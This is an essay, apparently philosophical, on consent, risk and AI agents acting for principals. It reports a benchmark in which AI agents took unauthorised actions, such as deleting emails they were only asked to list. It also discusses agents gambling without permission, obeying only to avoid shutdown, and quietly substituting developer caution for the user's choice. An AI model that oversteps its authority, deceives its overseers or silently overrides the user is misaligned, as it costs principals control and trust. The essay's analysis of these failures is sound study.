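Consent is valid only if the person has the capacity to give it, gives it voluntarily and understands what she is agreeing to. Even then, an act outside the scope of her consent remains a wrong.

Capacity is a fairly undemanding condition. *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent*, a talk, presents evidence that ordinary people consider a person's consent valid if she has the capacity to decide for herself, even if she doesn't make the particular decision rationally. On that view, the manager can accept or refuse the gamble even if her attitude to risk is mistaken. Her position also matters, since an intern who understood the risk equally well couldn't accept it on the firm's behalf.

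On Dougherty's account, a person's consent is involuntary, and so invalid, if she gives it because she thinks she will, or might, suffer a penalty for refusing, and that penalty would wrong her. The threat needn't be real. Someone who dances at gunpoint is just as coerced if the gun is unloaded. Suppose the company that makes the transfer tool has hinted that it will leak the firm's data unless the manager uses the tool. If she agrees for that reason, her consent is invalid even if the company is bluffing and the agent knows nothing about the threat. The £2,000 price of the careful route is not a penalty of this kind, because charging for a service doesn't wrong her.

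Dougherty admits that his principle is hard on people who act on consent in good faith. Millum and Bromwich soften this result by allowing that someone can act permissibly on consent that turns out to be invalid. The invalidity still matters if the effects can be reversed. An owner who gave away her lawn blower because she misheard a request can ask for it back. Likewise, an agent that discovered the threat after the move should tell the manager and offer to restore the old system if it can.

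How much a person must understand for her consent to be valid is more disputed. Millum and Bromwich think she needs to understand only that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. In one version of their example, Miguel's doctor carefully explains the risks, and a week later he says, "Risks? I'm sure this is safe—you're a doctor, after all!" Many people would doubt that his consent was valid, but Millum and Bromwich argue that the doctor has to disclose the risks and Miguel doesn't have to take them in. In their view, his consent would be invalid if she hid a risk that she had reason to think would matter to him, because she would be illegitimately controlling his decision. Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, similarly denies that ignorance makes a decision less autonomous, but allows that there may still be reason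 to offer people information.

This seems too lenient when the risk itself needs permission. If the agent asks, "May I use the fast route?", the manager could answer knowing only which tool it means. If it asks, "Will you accept a 10% chance of an £18,000 bill to save £2,000?", she has to understand the gamble to agree to it. The agent should ask the second question because it needs her to accept the gamble.

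The scope of consent depends on what both parties take the request to mean. In another of Millum and Bromwich's examples, a doctor asks Vincent whether she may put a needle in his arm. She means a large muscle biopsy needle, but he pictures the thin kind used for drawing blood. If he took her to be asking about medical needles in general, his consent covers the large one, even if it surprises him. If he took her to mean only the thin kind, they failed to communicate and he has consented to nothing. "The fast route" could cause the same problem if the agent means a tool that deletes each original as it goes and the manager thinks it means one that keeps the originals until the end.

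### How much to tell: the Montgomery case

The law on medical consent has a more detailed test of what a person needs to be told about a risk. In 1999 Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was just over five feet tall, was expecting her first baby. Diabetic women often have large babies, and in a vaginal birth they face a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the mother's pelvis. This emergency can injure the mother, but the chance that it causes the baby cerebral palsy or death is below 0.1%.

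Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, didn't mention it. She thought a serious injury was very unlikely, and she expected that any diabetic patient told of the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in women's interests. During the birth the baby's shoulders stuck, his oxygen supply failed, and he developed cerebral palsy.

The Scottish courts mainly asked whether a responsible body of doctors would also have kept quiet about the risk, and they found for the health board. The UK Supreme Court reversed their decision in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). The judges reasoned that judging how likely an injury is takes medical expertise, but that the patient should decide which risks to run with her own health. They held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives.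 A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The judges took the second part of this test from an Australian case about a woman who was already blind in one eye and whose surgeon had not told her that the operation could blind the other.

McLellan's prediction did not excuse her silence. If anything, it counted against her, because it showed she knew the risk would matter to her patient. It also helped prove that Montgomery would have chosen a caesarean and that her son would have been born unharmed.

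The ruling concerns negligence in medicine, and people have a stronger claim to control what happens to their bodies than a firm has over how its files are moved. But the test rests on a person's right to decide which risks to take, so it is a reasonable guide to what an agent should tell its principal. Anyone in the manager's position would attach significance to a one-in-ten chance of a bill nine times the price of the careful route. The agent should therefore tell her the probability, the worst case and the price of the alternative.

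The manager may need to know more than the probability of harm. The UK Supreme Court said that whether a risk is material can't be reduced to percentages, because it also depends on how the harm would affect the patient's life, what she stands to gain and what else she could do. A 0.1% chance of destroying the firm's only copy of its accounts might matter more to the manager than the 10% chance of a repair bill. The court also said that doctors don't do their duty by bombarding patients with technical information or routinely demanding a signature. An agent that gave the manager forty pages of transfer logs and an "approve" button would fail in the same way.

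The agent should also say how far it trusts its own figures. McLellan estimated that the baby would weigh 3.9 kilograms at birth, but it weighed 4.25. She would have offered Montgomery a caesarean if her estimate had been above 4 kilograms. She knew that such estimates could be wrong by 10% either way, but she ignored this because, she said, allowing for it would mean operating on nearly every diabetic mother.

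The agent's 10% is just as close to a threshold, because the fast route is cheaper on average only if the probability of a fault is below £2,000/£18,000, or about 11.1%. An error of little more than one percentage point would reverse the comparison, so even a risk-neutral manager has reason to ask where the 10% came from. On Millum and Bromwich's account, hiding the doubt could invalidate her consent. The agent is controlling her choice if it has good reason to think the figure is too low and says nothing. If it tells her that the figure is uncertain and the risk turns out to be 30%, she is like Miguel, who knew that his vaccine might have unknown risks.

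Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, gives a reason to expect such doubts to be common. A dog owner might learn that dog-walking in her country causes one serious accident per million hours. That figure covers every dog and every walker, and she can't reliably adjust it for her pit bull on her street. The agent's 10% might likewise come from moves by other firms with newer files. The agent could usefully say, "About one in ten moves with this tool has gone wrong, but your archive is older than most, and I can't tell how much difference that makes."

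The court accepted that a patient can decline to discuss the risks, and the manager can likewise tell the agent to proceed without discussing them. She has then chosen not to know, which is different from the agent choosing for her.

### When the agent is certain she would agree

Now suppose the manager is risk-neutral and the agent is certain she would accept the fast route, but it hasn't asked her about this move. The agent would learn nothing by asking, but whether it may go ahead depends on what she has already said or done.

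| Kind of consent | What has happened | Does the agent have permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | She heard about this gamble and said yes | Yes |
| Standing | She approved a class of gambles in advance | Yes, if this one belongs to the class |
| Implied | She asked for the move by 9 a.m., and both know that only the fast route is quick enough and what it risks | Yes |
| Hypothetical | She would say yes if asked | No |

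Implied consent is real consent that she communicates indirectly. As Millum and Bromwich point out, people regularly convey more than their words literally mean. She can convey permission to take the risky route by setting a deadline that only that route can meet, but not by simply asking for the records to be moved, because the careful route would also move them.

Hypothetical consent is different, because the manager hasn't communicated anything. Millum and Bromwich imagine someone who asks to borrow a friend's car and offers a game of cards in return. The friend says he'll think about it, but the borrower correctly predicts that he will agree and takes the car. The friend is outraged, and the borrower's correct prediction doesn't excuse taking it.

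They use the case against philosophers such as Hurd, who hold that consent is a state of mind and needs no communication. But even if Hurd is right, the agent's certainty isn't enough, because a manager who has never thought about the fast route isn't yet in a state of mind that could count as consent to it.

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, defends a moral role for hypothetical consent by separating two concerns about autonomy. Sovereignty is roughly having the final say over one's own affairs, and nonalienation is roughly living in a way that fits one's deepest commitments. The agent's prediction could show that the fast route fits the manager's outlook, which makes taking it much less objectionable than imposing it on someone who would hate the idea. But acting on that prediction still doesn't give her the final say. Walker, in *Value of choice*, argues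 that having the opportunity to choose sometimes matters to a patient, apart from the act of choosing. The manager might value being able to stop the gamble even though she never would.

This is not a grave wrong. A manager who would have agreed may not mind when she finds out, and in an emergency, when nobody can reach her, a good prediction may be the best guide available. The missing permission matters most if the fault occurs. A manager who had accepted the gamble would have no complaint against a careful agent, but this one can fairly say that the agent lost £18,000 of the firm's money on a gamble she never accepted.

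A standing permission lets the agent act with consent without asking before every move. Suppose the principal told the agent in January to take the fast route whenever it is cheaper on average and the worst case is below £20,000. The present move qualifies, so she has already consented to it and the agent doesn't need to predict whether she would. It should ask again if a fault would cost £25,000. It should also ask if it has learned that its past estimates were too low, because she approved the rule assuming the estimates were sound.

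The agent should take more care with vaguer permissions. Suppose the manager said "do it the usual way" when a second copy of the records limited any repair to £3,000. If someone has since deleted that copy, the risk is no longer the one they both had in mind, and her permission doesn't cover it. The agent should also describe the whole series of moves she is approving. Over a thousand moves like this one, she should expect about a hundred faults and a total repair bill of around £1.8 million, against £2 million for the careful route. That prospect could alarm or reassure a manager who happily accepts one such gamble. She can withdraw her permission before any particular move begins.

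### If nothing goes wrong

An agent that gambles without permission usually causes no harm. Philosophers call a risk that never turns into harm a pure risk, and they disagree about whether imposing one wrongs anyone.

One popular answer is that imposing a risk is wrong because the risk is itself a harm. Maheshwari (2021) calls this the Harm View in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek thinks imposing a risk on a person reduces her autonomy even if she never knows about it, much as laying traps on the ground limits where she can safely walk. A review of his work in Jotwell (2013), an online journal of legal scholarship, objects with the example of a man who eats his dinner unaware that someone is aiming a revolver at him with one bullet in six chambers. The person pulls the trigger, but the gun doesn't fire. Afterward, the man has all the options he had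 before, so it is hard to see how he has lost any autonomy.

Someone can doubt that a risk is itself a harm and still think that imposing it wrongs people. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, argues that risk is harmful in few cases or none, and concludes that if risk matters morally, its harmfulness can't be the reason. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* describes a drunk driver, Beth, who narrowly misses a pedestrian without his ever noticing. The paper rejects three recent attempts to show that the risk itself harmed him, but accepts that on several plausible accounts Beth wronged him.

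Nearly everything people do, however, puts others at some slight risk, so a general right against risk would forbid driving a car if it were absolute. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two replies. The first is that a risk violates the right only above some threshold. The second is that the right isn't absolute, and that anyone who infringes it owes compensation.

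On another approach, the right against a risk gets weaker as the risk gets smaller. In *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, a Stockholm University research plan, the philosopher Hecht attributes to David McCarthy the view that the strength of this right depends on the harm's badness multiplied by its probability. For the fast route, that product is £1,800, whoever bears the loss. Hecht objects that this measure ignores people's actual attitudes to risk. A manager with $k = 2$ finds the gamble as bad as a certain loss of £3,420, and on Hecht's proposal her right against it would be correspondingly stronger.

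The case for deferring to the manager doesn't depend on whether risk is itself a harm. The friend whose car disappeared has a complaint even if it comes back undamaged with a full tank, because the borrower used it without permission. An agent that exceeds its permission likewise wrongs the firm, as does an employee who bets the firm's money and wins. Whether risk is a harm matters more for people who have given the agent no instructions.

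### When the records belong to customers

If the records were instead files that 900 customers store with the firm, a fault would destroy files worth £20 to each customer, and the firm would pay nothing. The total loss would still be £18,000, and its probability would still be 10%. But even a very cautious manager would choose the fast route, because the customers would bear the risk instead of the firm.

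Her permission can't cover that risk. On Healey's account, consent cancels only a duty owed to the person who gives it or to someone in her care, such as her child. Healey describes two surgeons who agree to have sex when they should be operating to save a patient's life. Neither wrongs the other, but both seriously wrong the patient. Likewise, if the manager approves the fast route, the agent doesn't wrong the firm by taking it, but it may still wrong the customers.

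The customers could give permission themselves, and the firm may claim that they did so when they accepted its terms of service. Whether they did depends on what the terms led them to expect. Customers who agreed to ordinary storage presumably accepted a small chance of losing their files. A sentence about "transfer risks" on page 30 is a poor basis for claiming that they also accepted a one in ten chance of losing them so that the firm could save money.

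The firm can't seek permission for every slight risk, or it could never store anything. Some threshold for asking is therefore hard to avoid, and it must depend on how bad the harm would be. Burri quotes the philosopher James Lenman's comparison between a driver who imposes a one in a million risk of death on the locals and a man who imposes a one in ten risk of death on his neighbours by setting off explosions in his kitchen as a hobby. The explosions are plainly impermissible. A one in ten risk of losing £20 is much less serious, and a customer whose expected loss is £2 has only a weak complaint.

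Compensation could deal with that complaint. If the firm promises to pay each customer £20 after a fault, it faces the original gamble again, with a 10% chance of an £18,000 bill, and the manager can accept or refuse it on the firm's behalf. This works only if £20 makes up for the loss. If the files include the only photographs of someone's dead parents, no payment will replace them, and the agent should take the careful route unless the customers agree to the risk. A single move would expose all 900 customers, including any who refused.

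## What intent alignment asks of an agent facing a gamble

An agent that gambles with a firm's money without permission may have done nothing wrong by one well-known standard, as long as it is doing its best for the firm. In 2018 the researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. In an interview with the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), he called this property intent alignment. His example of a system without it is one that wants the future to contain a lot of paperclips when humanity wants to flourish.

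Christiano's standard applies to what the agent is trying to do, so an honest mistake doesn't breach it. An agent that takes the fast route because it wrongly believes the manager is risk-neutral is still aligned. A good result doesn't make an agent aligned, since an agent trying to bankrupt the firm could save it £2,000 by accident.

### Outcomes only, or the risks as well

Suppose the agent wants what the manager wants, to have the records in the new system at the lowest cost. It correctly puts the chance of a fault at 10%, takes the fast route without asking, and no fault occurs. The agent was aligned if "what she wants" means only the outcome, but it may not have been if the phrase also covers the risks it took to get there, because she might have preferred the careful route.

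Christiano's wording favours the wider reading, since people care how others act for them as well as what they achieve. The outcome reading is also incomplete, because the agent can't choose an outcome directly. It has to choose between a 90% chance of moving the records for free and a certain bill of £2,000. If values and probabilities don't settle which is better, wanting the same outcomes as the manager doesn't determine the agent's choice. It also needs a risk attitude, and if it uses its own, knowing that the manager's is different, it isn't trying to do what she wants.

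It is hard to describe what someone wants without including their attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two travellers, Pat and Matt, who dislike waiting in airports equally and dislike missing flights equally. Pat arrives three hours early and Matt arrives one hour early. They may want the same things and have different strategies, but Pat also seems to mind the wait less than Matt would, because it makes her less likely to miss her flight.

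On the wider reading, whether the agent was aligned when it gambled without permission depends on what it believed about the manager. If it knew she would refuse the gamble, it wasn't aligned, however the gamble turned out. If it wrongly thought she would accept, it was aligned but mistaken. If it was certain she would accept, and she would have, it was aligned and right about her.

Intent alignment therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent respects the manager's authority. A defender could reply that an aligned agent would ask about large gambles because managers usually want to be asked. Christiano thinks an aligned system would try to follow its operator's wishes about when to ask questions, considering how much the decision matters, how sure it is of the answer and how annoying the question would be. But a manager can find questions annoying without accepting a one in ten chance of an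 £18,000 bill.

Obedience doesn't guarantee intent alignment either. An agent might care only about finishing quickly, and take the careful route because it expects the manager to switch it off otherwise. She gets the route she chose, but she would be unwise to trust the agent with anything she can't watch. That danger is closer to Christiano's paperclip example, and far more serious than an unauthorised gamble by a well-meaning agent.

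### Proxies and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models of how an AI agent relates to its user. A proxy agent represents its user and should copy the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to produce good results, and its developer fixes its attitude to risk or allows only a narrow range.

Three investment portfolios from the broker Charles Schwab illustrate the tool model. Between 1970 and 2014, $10,000 would have grown to about $390,000 in the conservative portfolio and $892,000 in the aggressive one. The largest loss was 14% for the conservative portfolio and 44% for the aggressive one. Investors see these figures and choose, but experts limit the options, so nobody can pick an all-stock portfolio.

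The proxy model clearly supports deferring to the principal about risk. An assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in a manager's name misrepresents her if it takes chances she would never take. Clatterbuck and colleagues associate this model with the view that people care about risks for their own sake, and the tool model with the view that a risk attitude is only a means to other ends.

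These associations are weaker than they seem. Clatterbuck and colleagues say that doctors, unlike lawyers, don't act as representatives, yet Makins's argument for copying another person's risk attitude is about doctors. The firm's right to decide what happens to its money doesn't depend on whether the agent represents it. The driver of a hired van decides how fast to go, even though the van doesn't represent the driver. The manager can still make the decision when a tool has a fixed setting, provided she knows the setting and has an alternative. If an agent always takes whichever route is cheaper on average, she can refuse the gamble by not using that agent.

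Clatterbuck and colleagues also use a definition of alignment from Gabriel and colleagues, on which an aligned assistant benefits its user when the user asks it to and in the way the user expects. This requires benefit, control and predictability, which can conflict. Savers who control every investment tend to choose safe ones and retire with much less money, so more control can mean less benefit. Similarly, a manager who always insists on the careful route has full control, but on average she pays £200 more per move. A portfolio built by experts may also be more predictable than one a novice picks, even though the novice has less say in it.

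"Control" is ambiguous here, because an agent can choose as its user would without letting her decide anything. Clatterbuck and colleagues think the user in the proxy model gets control through the agent's calibration to her. But an agent that copied the manager perfectly could run her whole department without ever consulting her. An agent that let her switch between "careful" and "fast" would give her more of the control that authority requires, even if its default setting suited her badly.

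Calibration still has a practical advantage. A user whose agent acts as she would can accept a share of the responsibility for what it does. If it writes an email full of slurs that is out of character for her, she can fairly disown it. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that an agent that takes far greater risks than she can identify with could alienate her in the same way. If the agent gambled unasked and the fault occurred, the manager would have to explain to her finance director an £18,000 loss she never chose to risk.

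### When the agent can lose less than the firm

An agent can start with the firm's goals and still take risks that the firm wouldn't. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, model an agent that collects rewards over a series of choices and has to stop when its budget runs out. The budget can't fall below zero. So if the budget is $b$ and an outcome has reward $R$, the agent counts only

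$$\tilde{R} = \max(-b, R),$$

even if its principal has to bear the rest of the loss.

One of their examples is an assistant whose user will leave if his satisfaction, now at 10 points, runs out. The assistant has one answer left. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of adding 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 20, which is worth 7 points on average. A very detailed answer has a 95% chance of adding 10 points and a 5% chance of losing 100, which is worth 4.5. The moderate answer is better for the user. But the assistant can lose only the 10 points it has, so it values the moderate answer at 8 points and the detailed one at 9, and gives the detailed one.

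In the records case, suppose the fast route has a 20% chance of a fault. Its expected cost is then £3,600, so even a risk-neutral manager would pay £2,000 for the careful route. But the agent has a budget of £5,000 and ignores any loss beyond that. It therefore calculates the fast route's expected cost as only 0.2 × £5,000 = £1,000 and takes the gamble.

The same budget can make the agent too cautious if it has more work ahead. Suppose the chance of a fault is 10% again, and the agent expects to earn £20,000 in rewards from later jobs, which it would lose if it ran out of money. It now counts the fast route as costing 0.1 × (£5,000 + £20,000) = £2,500, and takes the careful one. If the firm could give the later jobs to another agent, a risk-neutral manager would prefer the fast route at £1,800.

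Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove a similar pattern more generally. An agent with a large enough budget maximises expected reward, but one with a small budget tends to gamble when its task is nearly over and play safe when it has a long way to go. These risk preferences arise even though the agent is only instructed to maximise total reward. The agent's planning horizon can therefore also cause problems if the principal cares about consequences further ahead than the agent does.

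Bigger penalties don't solve the problem, because an agent that can lose only £5,000 will treat a £1 million penalty for a fault the same as an £18,000 one. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that a designer can instead reward outcomes that only a safe action can produce. If the chance of a fault is 20%, a bonus of just over £1,000 for a move that ends with a £2,000 fee would make the agent take the careful route. This may not work if the safe and risky actions share outcomes.

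They also ran a small test on language models. Each model had $1 and chose each round between a silver coin that always paid $1 and a gold coin that was equally likely to win or lose $10. The game ended if the model ran out of money. With three rounds and plenty of time to reason, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all started with the gold coin. This is the better choice for a player who can lose only $1. The expected final sum is about $6.88 when starting with gold and $6.50 when starting with silver. When told to answer quickly, the same models chose silver. With ten rounds, every model chose silver.

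The test is weak evidence about how agents treat other people's money. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present it as qualitative, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used. The prompt told each model to maximise its returns and didn't mention anyone who would have to pay the other $9. The published answers are also inconsistent about the cap on losses. Gemini 2.5 Pro applied it in the three-round game but subtracted the full $10 in the ten-round game. Still, the theoretical model suggests that "sharing the firm's goals" must include counting the losses the firm would bear after the agent's own budget is gone.

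### Staying within authority

The American Law Institute's definition of agency requires an agent to act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. Intent alignment mostly concerns the first requirement. The law deals with the second partly through the idea of authority. An agent has actual authority to do something if it reasonably believes that the principal wants it done. That belief must be based on what the principal has said or done, so a guess about the principal's character isn't enough, even if it's accurate.

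An instruction to move the records plausibly gives the agent authority to use ordinary methods without asking about each one. Whether a method with a one in ten chance of an £18,000 bill counts as ordinary depends on how the firm usually works and what the manager told the agent. If the agent exceeds its authority, the principal may still have to deal with the result. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention that a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a refund that its chatbot had promised against company policy. By contrast, a car dealership wasn't bound when a user manipulated its chatbot into offering a car for $1.

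*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how often AI agents exceed the authority their users give them. In its opening example, a user named Emily asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived and deleted some of them. Those emails were unimportant, so she has lost nothing, just as the firm loses nothing from a lucky gamble.

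Zhang and colleagues collected 44 real cases of agents overstepping and turned them into 286 tasks in a simulated environment. For each task they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as completing it, and one or more actions the user hadn't authorised. The agent could always complete the task without overstepping, but nothing prevented it from overstepping. A simulated user answered the agent's questions and otherwise stayed silent. Many tasks also put some pressure on the agent to overstep, for example by including an unauthorised shortcut that took fewer steps than the permitted method.

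GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 were each tested at low and high reasoning effort in three agent frameworks. The agents took unauthorised actions in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and framework. The rate was 19.1% among completed runs, so completing the task did not indicate that an agent had stayed within its authority.

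Several comparisons bear on the agent that gambles and wins:

| Runs compared | Overstepped | Overstepped |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action directly harmful / not directly harmful | 17.9% | 20.8% |
| Low / high reasoning effort | 19.3% | 19.1% |
| Malicious instructions planted in the task / ordinary pressures | 17.6% | 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing / did not | 14.0% | 21.6% |

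The difference between harmful and harmless actions was not statistically significant overall. Testing only for damage would have missed more than a third of the oversteps. More reasoning didn't help overall, and in the coin game it had led the models to take more risk, so there is little reason to expect an agent to recognise the limits of its authority just by thinking for longer.

The last row of the table doesn't show that consulting prevented anything, because agents that were already more careful may also have asked more questions. The simulated user also had precise preferences and instructions to refuse every unauthorised action the agent proposed. A real manager might be busy or inconsistent, or might approve a request without reading it after seeing many others. Zhang and colleagues accept that only studies with real people could show whether asking causes agents to overstep less.

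They also claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them, which goes further than their evidence. They built the tasks from known failures and included many of the pressures to tempt the agent, so the rate in everyday use could be much lower. But they counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others. Each run had a five-minute limit, so the results may not carry over to longer jobs. A language model judged every run, though it agreed with a human about overstepping in 97 of the 100 runs they both judged.

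We also learn little about gambles from these tasks. Zhang and colleagues compared harmful actions with harmless ones, but didn't vary the odds of harm while keeping the user's instruction the same. An agent could do well on their test by never deleting an email without permission, and still decide for itself whether to take a one-in-ten chance of an £18,000 bill.

### What developers ask of their models

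Developers' published guidelines for their models offer some guidance on who should settle such details. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) tells its models to obey users and developers except in specific categories of case that call for a refusal or a safer response. So if the manager says "careful", the model should take the careful route. Askell and Carlsmith similarly want Claude to respect decisions within a user's purview.

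Things are less clear when she hasn't said anything. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI expects agents with incomplete instructions to fill in details themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. The choice of route could count as one of those details. It surely would if the risk were £10 and surely wouldn't if the risk could close the firm, but where an £18,000 repair falls between those depends on the firm. Controlling side effects doesn't settle the matter either, because the careful route has a £2,000 fee.

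The *Model Spec* also lists ways to limit the harm from a model's errors, including expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. That supports telling the manager about the gamble. But the advice is about errors, and an agent that correctly estimates a 10% risk of a fault hasn't necessarily made an error if the fault occurs. The same advice would be useful for risks that the agent fully understands.

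Anthropic puts more emphasis on oversight. *Claude's new constitution*, a summary of the longer document by Askell and Carlsmith, begins its list of desired properties with not undermining appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI. This caution protects people's ability to correct an AI system. An agent can exercise it and still take the fast route for a manager who has chosen that route, since she can still stop or replace the agent.

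Askell and Carlsmith attribute most foreseeable failures of AI models to harmful values, limited knowledge, or too little wisdom to turn good values into good actions. The agent that gambles unasked has good values and knows the odds. If it has gone wrong, the most likely cause is a lack of wisdom, because it failed to see that the decision wasn't its own. They also contrast giving Claude clear rules with cultivating its judgment. A clear rule, such as asking before any gamble that could cost more than £10,000, would make the agent easier for the manager to predict, but good judgment would better handle the 0.1% chance of destroying the firm's only accounts, a loss that might have no price in pounds.

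### Caution that defers and caution that replaces

A developer could also train an agent to accept a somewhat worse average result in return for less risk. Whether this is deference depends on how the agent uses its caution.

An intent-aligned agent should usually pause before an irreversible step so that its principal can decide whether to take it. Suppose a manager asks an agent to move some records, and the fast route deletes the originals as it goes. The agent can wait for her answer before starting, because she can no longer choose the route once the originals are gone. Unless the move is urgent, she loses only a little time.

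Taking the careful route without asking spends £2,000 that the firm won't get back, so it doesn't leave everything open, though it may seem to. The careful route suits a manager with a $k$ of 2, but it costs a risk-neutral manager £200 on average, and she probably won't notice. An agent that is too bold produces an £18,000 bill about once in ten moves, and somebody will ask why. If the agent is too cautious, the moves succeed and there is no incident to investigate, but after a thousand of them the firm has spent about £200,000 more than it needed to. A developer that hears mainly about accidents will therefore be tempted to build in too much caution.

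A cautious default can still be deferential if the manager knows about it and can change it. Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven arrangements, ranging from agents fully calibrated to the user to agents with a single risk attitude fixed by the developer. Under one of them, an agent might start out risk-neutral and become slightly averse to risk when it works for a cautious user. That slight change may not be enough to affect what the agent does. In the records case, the choice flips only when $k$ reaches about 1.12, so if the agent moved from 1 to 1.1, a manager with a $k$ of 2 would still get the fast route. Such an agent compromises between her attitude and its developer's, which makes sense only if the developer is entitled to a say.

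The difference is clearest when the manager has heard the figures and says, "take the fast route." If the agent takes it, its caution was only a default until she decided. If it refuses, it is applying its developer's attitude to risk instead of hers. Refusing might still be justified if customers would bear the loss or if no reasonable person would accept the risk, but deference to her would not be the reason. The agent should refuse openly, because if it quietly took the careful route, she couldn't object or give the job to someone else.

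## Whose risk attitude counts when a system acts for many people

A developer that builds its own caution into an agent applies it to every firm that uses the agent. If 1,000 firms each ask a copy of the agent to move one archive, the developer's setting determines how much risk the copies take in all 1,000 moves. A setting that suits one manager may look wrong for the 1,000 moves taken together.

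Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent that can't be morally responsible for its choices makes them on behalf of some human, and it is often unclear which one. It may act for a "low-level" agent, such as its user or the driver or doctor it replaces. Or it may act for a "high-level" agent, such as a designer or regulator, who can control how many copies behave. ("Proxy" has a wider sense here than in Clatterbuck and colleagues' contrast between proxies and tools.)

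People who discuss how machines should handle hard choices often assume the first answer without argument. Between 2016 and 2020, MIT's Moral Machine website asked people around the world what a self-driving car should do in unavoidable crashes. In a post for the London School of Economics, Thoma points out that the project considered one car facing one choice, although a designer decides how thousands of cars will behave. The scenarios also left out uncertainty, where the difference matters most.

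### The rescue centre and the lane change

In Thoma's first case, an automated rescue centre must send a team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Every life counts equally, and the accidents are otherwise alike. Going to the second saves 1.5 people on average, so a risk-neutral centre sends the team there. Thoma thinks many human coordinators would choose the first, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. For readers who doubt this, she lowers the chance of saving three people to 34%. The average is then 1.02, so a risk-neutral centre still chooses the second accident, even though the team will probably save nobody there.

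In Thoma's second case, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the side of the road while another car, with two people in it, comes up behind in the next lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills both people in the other car. Its own passenger is safe either way. Staying causes 0.003 deaths on average and changing lanes causes 0.002, so a risk-neutral car changes lanes. She expects that many people would stay, even after reflection, to rule out any chance of killing two people.

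Designers usually specify a function that scores outcomes, then program or train the agent to maximise the expected score. This makes the agent risk-neutral about whatever the score measures. Thoma argues that an agent acting for the individual coordinator or driver should at least sometimes be able to choose more cautiously.

### The same choices from the designer's side

Now suppose a designer must settle 100 independent rescues with one policy. Always choosing the first accident saves exactly 100 people. Always choosing the second saves 150 on average, and it saves fewer than 100 only if the team succeeds at most 33 times. If $X$ is the number of successes, the chance of that is

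$$P(X \le 33) = \sum_{j=0}^{33} \binom{100}{j}\, 2^{-100} \approx 0.0004,$$

or about 0.04%. A designer who still insisted on the first accident would be giving up around 50 lives to avoid a very small chance of doing worse.

The lane change needs more repetitions because crashes are rare. Over 100,000 independent cases, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and has only about a 0.1% chance of killing fewer than 250. Changing lanes kills 200 on average and has about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250. So for the designer, changing lanes is almost certain to save lives, even though it looked risky in a single case. Thoma concludes that someone choosing for so many cases should make each car risk-neutral.

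A driver who meets such a situation once in her life has no similar reason to accept risk neutrality. The other 99,999 cases don't change her odds, and neither does a rule that makes every other car risk-neutral. Thoma contrasts the cautious driver's position with real coordination problems, in which each person has her own reason to accept a common rule. For example, if owners can choose how selfishly their cars drive, everyone may pick the selfish setting even though all would prefer a world of considerate cars.

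The designer's argument also depends on how much better the risky option is. With Thoma's 34% chance of saving three, the risky policy has about a 46% chance of saving fewer than 100 people over 100 rescues. Even after 10,000 rescues, it has about an 8% chance of having saved fewer people than the safe policy. The designer of a system used worldwide might face that many choices, but a regional rescue service probably won't, so it can't justify the gamble by saying it is almost certain to save more people overall.

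### Samuelson's fallacy of large numbers

The economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Samuelson thought this was a mistake. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single bet however much he had already won or lost. Then after 99 bets he would rather stop than take the hundredth, so he should prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning, he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

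Repeating a favorable gamble makes an overall loss less likely but increases the amount that could be lost, so it is a fallacy to think that repetition makes risk disappear. In the rescue case, the standard deviation of the number saved rises from 1.5 people for one choice to 15 for a hundred. Over those hundred choices, the risky policy could in principle save nobody, while the safe one would save 100.

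Samuelson's argument assumes expected utility theory, and Thoma agrees that the theory can't easily accommodate someone who is cautious about a single choice but bold about a hundred like it. She replies that nobody in her cases has both preferences, because the designer faces the choices together and the driver doesn't. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that the designer's preference is the right one.

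A single planner can also have both preferences on Buchak's theory. With the risk function $r(p) = p^2$, one risky rescue is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 lives, so the planner takes the certain life. Two are worth 1.875, still less than the two certain lives. But three are worth

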